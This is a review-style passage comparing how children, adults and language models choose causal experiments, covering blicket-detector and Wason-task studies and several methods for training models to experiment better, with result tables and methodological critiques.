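Kosoy and colleagues let 85 children aged four and five play with an on-screen detector and three objects, two of them blickets. Some had first watched one machine of each kind, while others had seen demonstrations that fitted many rules. In every group, the children lit the machine within half a minute on average but kept experimenting, for about three minutes in total.

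Among the children who had seen both kinds of machine, 71% produced enough evidence for a perfect reasoner to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of the others. The children also tested less efficiently than an ideal program, which needs 3.55 tests on average to distinguish the eleven structures that the researchers considered. About two thirds of the children tried the same objects in different orders, and about 18% tested the empty machine. Those tests are useless if the only question is which of the two rules applies, but nobody had told the children that order didn't matter.

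Earlier studies found that adults who watch a fixed series of demonstrations tend to assume the "any one" rule, even when the evidence favours "all together". GX-Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, found that language agents similarly favoured "any one" and had trouble with "all together".

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, tested whether adults are better at finding which objects activate a machine when they choose the tests themselves. They used four objects, two of which activated the machine, and three groups of 102 adults. One group ran its own tests, another watched someone else's, and the third proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. Under the "all together" rule, 69% of the first group identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers and 12% of the proposers.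 The researchers conclude that people benefit from seeing the results of their own tests, and that planning tests is not enough. That is plausible, but the proposers may also have done worse because they were confused by results that didn't match their tests.

Six older language models also ran their own tests, with 24 trials for each rule. The table shows how often people and models identified both the objects and the rule.

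| | All together | Any one | Tests per success, all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults running their own tests | 67% | 94% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% | 12.0 |

Every model did worse under the "all together" rule, and so did the adults. Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind the best human explorers, whom they define as people who got everything right. But GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules.

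### Tests that can only agree

In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them test other triples. Somebody who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 3, which the guess excludes, would also have got a "yes" and shown that the guess was too narrow. Confirmation bias here means preferring tests that should get a "yes" if the current guess is right.

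In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave this task to eight language models, three of them both with and without written reasoning. Each of the 80 test episodes began with a triple that fitted four rules, including the hidden one. The model then had 45 rounds to state a guess, test a triple and learn whether it fitted the hidden rule. The researchers counted a test as compatible if the triple fitted the model's current guess and incompatible if it didn't.

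They also tried a prompt that psychologists had developed for people. It tells the model to pick a property of the last triple and test a triple with the opposite property. The table shows the results for models with written reasoning.

| Model | Rule found: plain → opposites prompt | Incompatible tests per compatible test: plain → opposites prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% → 36% | 0.15 → 0.35 |
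| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 48% | 0.19 → 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% → 61% | 0.14 → 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% → 46% | 0.32 → 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% → 59% | 0.36 → 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% → 78% | 0.66 → 0.75 |

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement "from 42% to 56%", which matches only these six, averaged over the opposites prompt and another that asks for two complementary rules. Without written reasoning, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the opposites prompt and fell to 13% with the complementary-rules prompt.

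Models that ran more incompatible tests generally found more rules, but confirmation bias can't fully explain the results. QwQ-32B improved by nine points while its mix of tests hardly changed. Written reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

Jhaveri and colleagues also acknowledge that a compatible test can refute a guess if the true rule is narrower than the guess. They consider the measure suitable for their task because most of its hidden rules are broad, but this weakness can matter in other tasks, such as the blicket detector. Suppose the learner guesses "either A or B" and the truth is "A and B together". Placing A alone refutes the guess, yet it counts as compatible because the guess predicts a light. The only incompatible tests are C alone and the empty machine, and the machine stays dark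 in both under either rule. A learner therefore needs tests for which the rival explanations predict different results, whichever result its own guess predicts.

The researchers also ran 192 blicket episodes with four or eight objects and two or three blickets, and added a third rule, exclusive-or. Going from four objects to eight raises the number of possible sets of blickets from 16 to 256. The opposites prompt helped all five reasoning models, most of all Qwen3-32B, which went from 57% to 86%. Two of the four models without written reasoning got worse.

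Better-chosen tests can expose a wrong guess that CausaLab's consistency check cannot detect. If every triple so far has fitted both the guess and the true rule, checking the guess against those triples will not reveal the error.

### Rewarding errors in a causal model

A prompt must be supplied every time, whereas training can make better experiments part of the agent's policy. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, trained an agent to look for mistakes in a causal model of its environment. In their grid world, food restores health and keys open chests. In two of the three layouts, the agent usually has a key by the time it eats, so having a key becomes a false cue for better health. The agent's observations also sometimes show food that isn't there, which makes food a noisy predictor of health and makes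 it tempting to add the key to the model as a cause.

The method repeats a cycle:

1. A linear model predicts each feature of the world from the features one step earlier. Training pushes unnecessary weights towards zero, and the large ones that remain become the arrows of a causal graph.
2. The researchers calculate a reward from this graph and train the agent to maximise it.
3. The agent's new episodes join the old data, and the model learns from all of them.

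They compared three rewards. The "loss" reward is the model's total squared prediction error. The "edge" reward is based on one chosen arrow, such as key → health, and the agent gets it by making the supposed cause high and the supposed effect low. The "node" reward is based on one chosen feature, and the agent gets it by setting that feature to a target value while changing little else.

Suppose the model has learned that health rises by 1 when the agent eats while holding a key. Under the loss reward, the agent can open a chest, which uses up the key, and then eat. The model predicts no change, health rises by 1, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for the error. With enough such episodes in the data, holding a key no longer helps the model predict health.

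In the layout with randomly placed items and no false cue, random behaviour was enough to find the correct graph. In the other two layouts, random behaviour and training on the game's ordinary reward almost never found it, while the new rewards often did. The loss reward worked best. The other two new rewards depend on choosing the right arrow or feature first, and they stopped producing good policies as the number of features grew.

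Volodin and colleagues wanted the causal graph that does best under the worst policy:

min over G of max over π of L(G, π)

L is the prediction error of graph G on data from policy π. The objective resembles minimax regret, except that the adversary chooses the agent's behaviour instead of the level. A random policy is a poor substitute for that adversary if the situation that reveals the graph's errors is hard to reach. If reaching it takes ten correct moves in a row, with two options each time, a random policy succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Lyle and colleagues' exploration strategy addresses this difficulty.

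The experiments are small, with ten runs for each version of the main comparison, and the researchers designed the features by hand. They measured whether the method recovered the graph but did not test whether an agent that used the graph would do better in a shifted environment. Rewarding error could also keep the agent watching a lamp that flickers at random, which would produce errors forever without teaching it anything.

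### Rewarding information

An agent that chooses experiments by expected information gain ignores the flickering lamp if the flicker is equally likely under every hypothesis, because watching it gains zero bits. Two methods from 2026 use expected information gain to train language models. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) have the model write out its reasoning and then propose an experiment. A separate probabilistic model calculates how informative the experiment is. The reward adds up the gains over several steps, so the model can be rewarded for an experiment that makes later ones more useful. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) combines the information gain with a score for the outcome of the task.

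Both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After training, the model can propose experiments without a separate search for the most informative one.

This reward depends on the list of hypotheses. If the list contains only "any one" and "all together", trying the objects in a different order gains zero bits, so training would discourage it. Two thirds of the children tried different orders, which would be the better habit in a world where order matters.

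Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, tested agents on detectors that break the usual assumptions, including one whose rule changes partway through. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. One version had a fixed four-stage plan, from trying single objects to verifying a conclusion. Another added monitors that checked for signs of trouble and could insert a new stage and a message that the rule appeared to have changed. Over 1,085 trials, the plan accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, while the monitors mainly stopped the agent from settling on an outdated rule. Neither addition reliably helped when order mattered or when the detector worked only some of the time. The designers had written a monitor for each of these surprises in advance, so the agents chose from a longer list of possibilities and did not think of the new one themselves.

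### Learning from records

An agent that learns offline can't run experiments, but it can train more often on the most informative records. Gupta and colleagues train several value networks on the same data and measure how much the networks disagree about an action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the alternatives. The researchers then sample records with more disagreement more often during training. Another version favours records with a large prediction error. Neither version requires knowing the false cue in advance.

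Suppose 10 of 1,000 driving records break the link between a cue and the right action. A batch of 100 records drawn uniformly contains one of them on average. If records are instead drawn in proportion to a score, and each of those 10 scores 20 times as high as an ordinary record, the average rises to about 17.

The researchers tested active sampling on a traffic-light task, a maze whose goal was usually in the same place, and a car-racing game. Ordinary sampling also reduced the confusion if training went on long enough, but active sampling needed far fewer samples. Its success depended on how well the networks' disagreement reflected real uncertainty. The method also needs at least a few records that break the correlation. If the maze's goal had been in the same place in every record, the agent couldn't have learned from resampling them what to do when the goal moved.

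Records can also contain somebody else's experiments. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen et al., 2023) shows that an agent can learn how to experiment from passive data alone. Suppose the records show an expert trying each object on a new blicket detector and then using the ones that worked. An agent that copies only the final choice learns which objects worked on old machines, but one that learns the whole procedure, including how the expert's choice depended on the results, can run its own tests on a machine it has never seen.

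Explanations in the data made this kind of learning easier. The researchers don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they leave open whether it would work in practice without their simplifying assumptions. They expect additional training in an active setting to produce more robust strategies.

This works only if the demonstrator experiments, as *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, by Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), illustrates. They trained imitators on records from blicket detectors. The quiz that followed covered three objects and had a maximum score of 3. Imitators of two agents trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.14 and 0.26, because those agents had explored too little. Imitators of a random policy scored 0.16, but this rose to 2.37 when the random policy had to run 15 tests before the quiz.

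### Training on Openhagen Worlds

Lorup trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on Openhagen Worlds by expert iteration, in which the model attempts each training puzzle several times and then learns to reproduce its decisions from the successful attempts. Training ran for three rounds on 12 families of puzzles, then four more on 23 families. The later rounds also included some successful episodes from two stronger models.

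On new instances from the twelve families, success rose from 9.0% to 14.8%. Part of this gain came from better formatting. In group testing, where the agent has to find a contaminated sample, success rose from 33% to 80%, but the original model had ended 59% of those episodes with replies that contained no legal action. Success on the other eleven families rose by 3.4 percentage points. The model barely improved on families where it had never succeeded, because it had no successful attempts of its own to learn from.

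The training left out three other families. Success on these doubled from 8.3% to 16.7%, with all of the gain in two of the three. However, Lorup had chosen them because each closely resembles a family used in training. For instance, finding a counterfeit coin by weighing is much like finding a contaminated sample by pooled tests.

The training also made the model more likely to answer the joint-effect questions in the causal-intervention family from passive observations, which occasionally give an acceptable estimate. It answered 5 of 23 such questions without intervening before training, and 19 of 24 afterwards. Its overall success rate in this family was only 11% at the start, so lucky estimates could make up a large share of its correct answers, and keeping every successful episode for training would keep those too. This is shortcut learning, which the suite's admission rule is meant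 to prevent.

Lorup also tried online reinforcement learning in two new families of simulated laboratory work. In a "replication world", the agent receives a claim about a treatment, a data table and a budget. It has to notice, for example, whether the treatment went to individual animals or to whole cages, and analyse the data accordingly. It then judges the claim, plans and runs a replication, and gives a final decision. The reward is 1 if a program accepts every part of the work and 0 otherwise. Each of the 16 updates used eight attempts at each of 24 new worlds.

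| Test | Before | After training on replication |
|---|---|---|
| New replication worlds | 22.1% | 72.1% |
| Comparing two measurement methods | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Broader laboratory data analysis | 50.1% | 60.5% |
| Complete workflows based on real studies | 44.7% | 45.4% |

The improvement on replication is large, though it comes from a single training run. It didn't carry over to the other new family, comparing measurement methods, where the agent chooses which samples to measure. When a second run replaced a third of the replication worlds with method comparison, the model improved on both, reaching 58.3% on replication and 32.8% on method comparison.

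The gain on broader data analysis came from finishing more often. The share of questions the model answered in the right format and within its token limit rose from 81% to 98%. On questions it had answered both before and after training, its accuracy stayed at about 64%. The model also failed a check that Lorup had registered in advance. It solved four of seven problems based on real data, down from six, and the check allowed a drop of at most one. With only seven problems, the drop could easily be chance, and an earlier version from the same run passed.

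### Training on causal calculations

In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a model to answer causal questions from information in the prompt. Their dataset, CauGym, contains problems generated from random causal graphs with ten variables. Each problem gives the relevant arrows and probabilities, and the model has to find one of seven quantities, such as the average effect of a treatment or the part of the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. The variable names are realistic, shuffled or meaningless.

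The researchers started with a 14-billion-parameter model that answered 27.2% of the test questions correctly. They trained it briefly on worked solutions, which raised its score to 51.0%, and then compared five methods.

| Method | What the model learns from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs of good and bad solutions | 52.4% |
| KTO | Single solutions, marked good or bad | 57.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked solutions | 70.2% |
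| PPO | Rewards for its own attempts | 92.1% |
| GRPO | Rewards for its own attempts | 93.5% |

PPO and GRPO reward only a correct final answer and the right format. OpenAI's o3, an older model without this training, scored 55.4%.

Some of that gap may come from the wording of the test's questions. In the paper's worked example, appearance is "high" with probability 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when it is high. The question is whether, in cases of low congestion, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. The correct answer is no, but the official answer is "yes". A model trained on such examples can learn the convention, while an untrained model that reasons correctly is marked wrong. o3 scored only 30% on questions of this type, which concern the effect of treatment on the treated. It is unclear how many questions have the same fault.

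Several test sets check whether the training produced more than familiarity with the wording:

- The rephrased set keeps the problem and changes the wording. PPO and GRPO averaged 85.7% on it, about seven points lower than on the original questions.
- The omitted set removes the instruction that names the quantity to calculate, so the model has to infer it from the question.
- The deconfounding set contains only questions that require an adjustment for a confounder.
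- The redundant set adds two true but useless facts.
- The insufficient set removes two necessary facts. The right response is that the problem can't be solved.

Chen and colleagues report that the trained models generalise well and are robust to noisy data. But the insufficient set is easier than real life because the prompt specifies what to write if information is missing. More importantly for choosing experiments, every CauGym problem supplies the causal graph and rules out unmentioned factors, so the model never has to work out whether a hidden confounder exists or what test would reveal one.

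### A general habit or skill at one kind of task

The best evidence for a general habit comes from the number-rule experiments. Jhaveri and colleagues collected tests that Qwen3-8B had chosen under the opposites prompt, and trained the same model to choose such tests without the prompt. The trained model did better on blicket detectors, which were not part of the training, though not as well as with the prompt. It also improved on competition mathematics when it could retry up to five times after a wrong answer, and its final score on AIME 2025 rose from 33% to 60%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the gains in mathematics were small enough to be due to chance.

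Something general evidently transferred to the smaller model, but it may not have been a habit of testing causes. The mathematics problems only require the model to abandon a failed approach and try another. None of the paper's three training set-ups trains the model on tests it had chosen under the plain prompt. Without that control, some of the gain could come from extra practice at long exchanges with feedback.

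Other held-out tests suggest narrower learning. The reinforcement-learning agents that Kosoy, Chan and colleagues trained on blicket detectors could tell the two rules apart but failed to identify the blickets in arrangements left out of training, though they had only a handful of arrangements to learn from. Lorup's replication training more than tripled success on new replication worlds but did not improve performance on method comparison. Success on new instances of a trained family shows that the model hasn't memorised the answers, but it may still have learned a procedure that works only in that family.

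A test of the general habit would have to give the agent an unfamiliar problem in which the passive data suggest a wrong answer and an experiment would correct it, without telling the agent to run one. It would also have to score whether the agent ran the experiment before answering. Lorup's joint-effect questions come fairly close, although they belong to a trained family and the agent knows it can intervene. On those questions, training reduced the share of episodes with an intervention from 78% to 21%.
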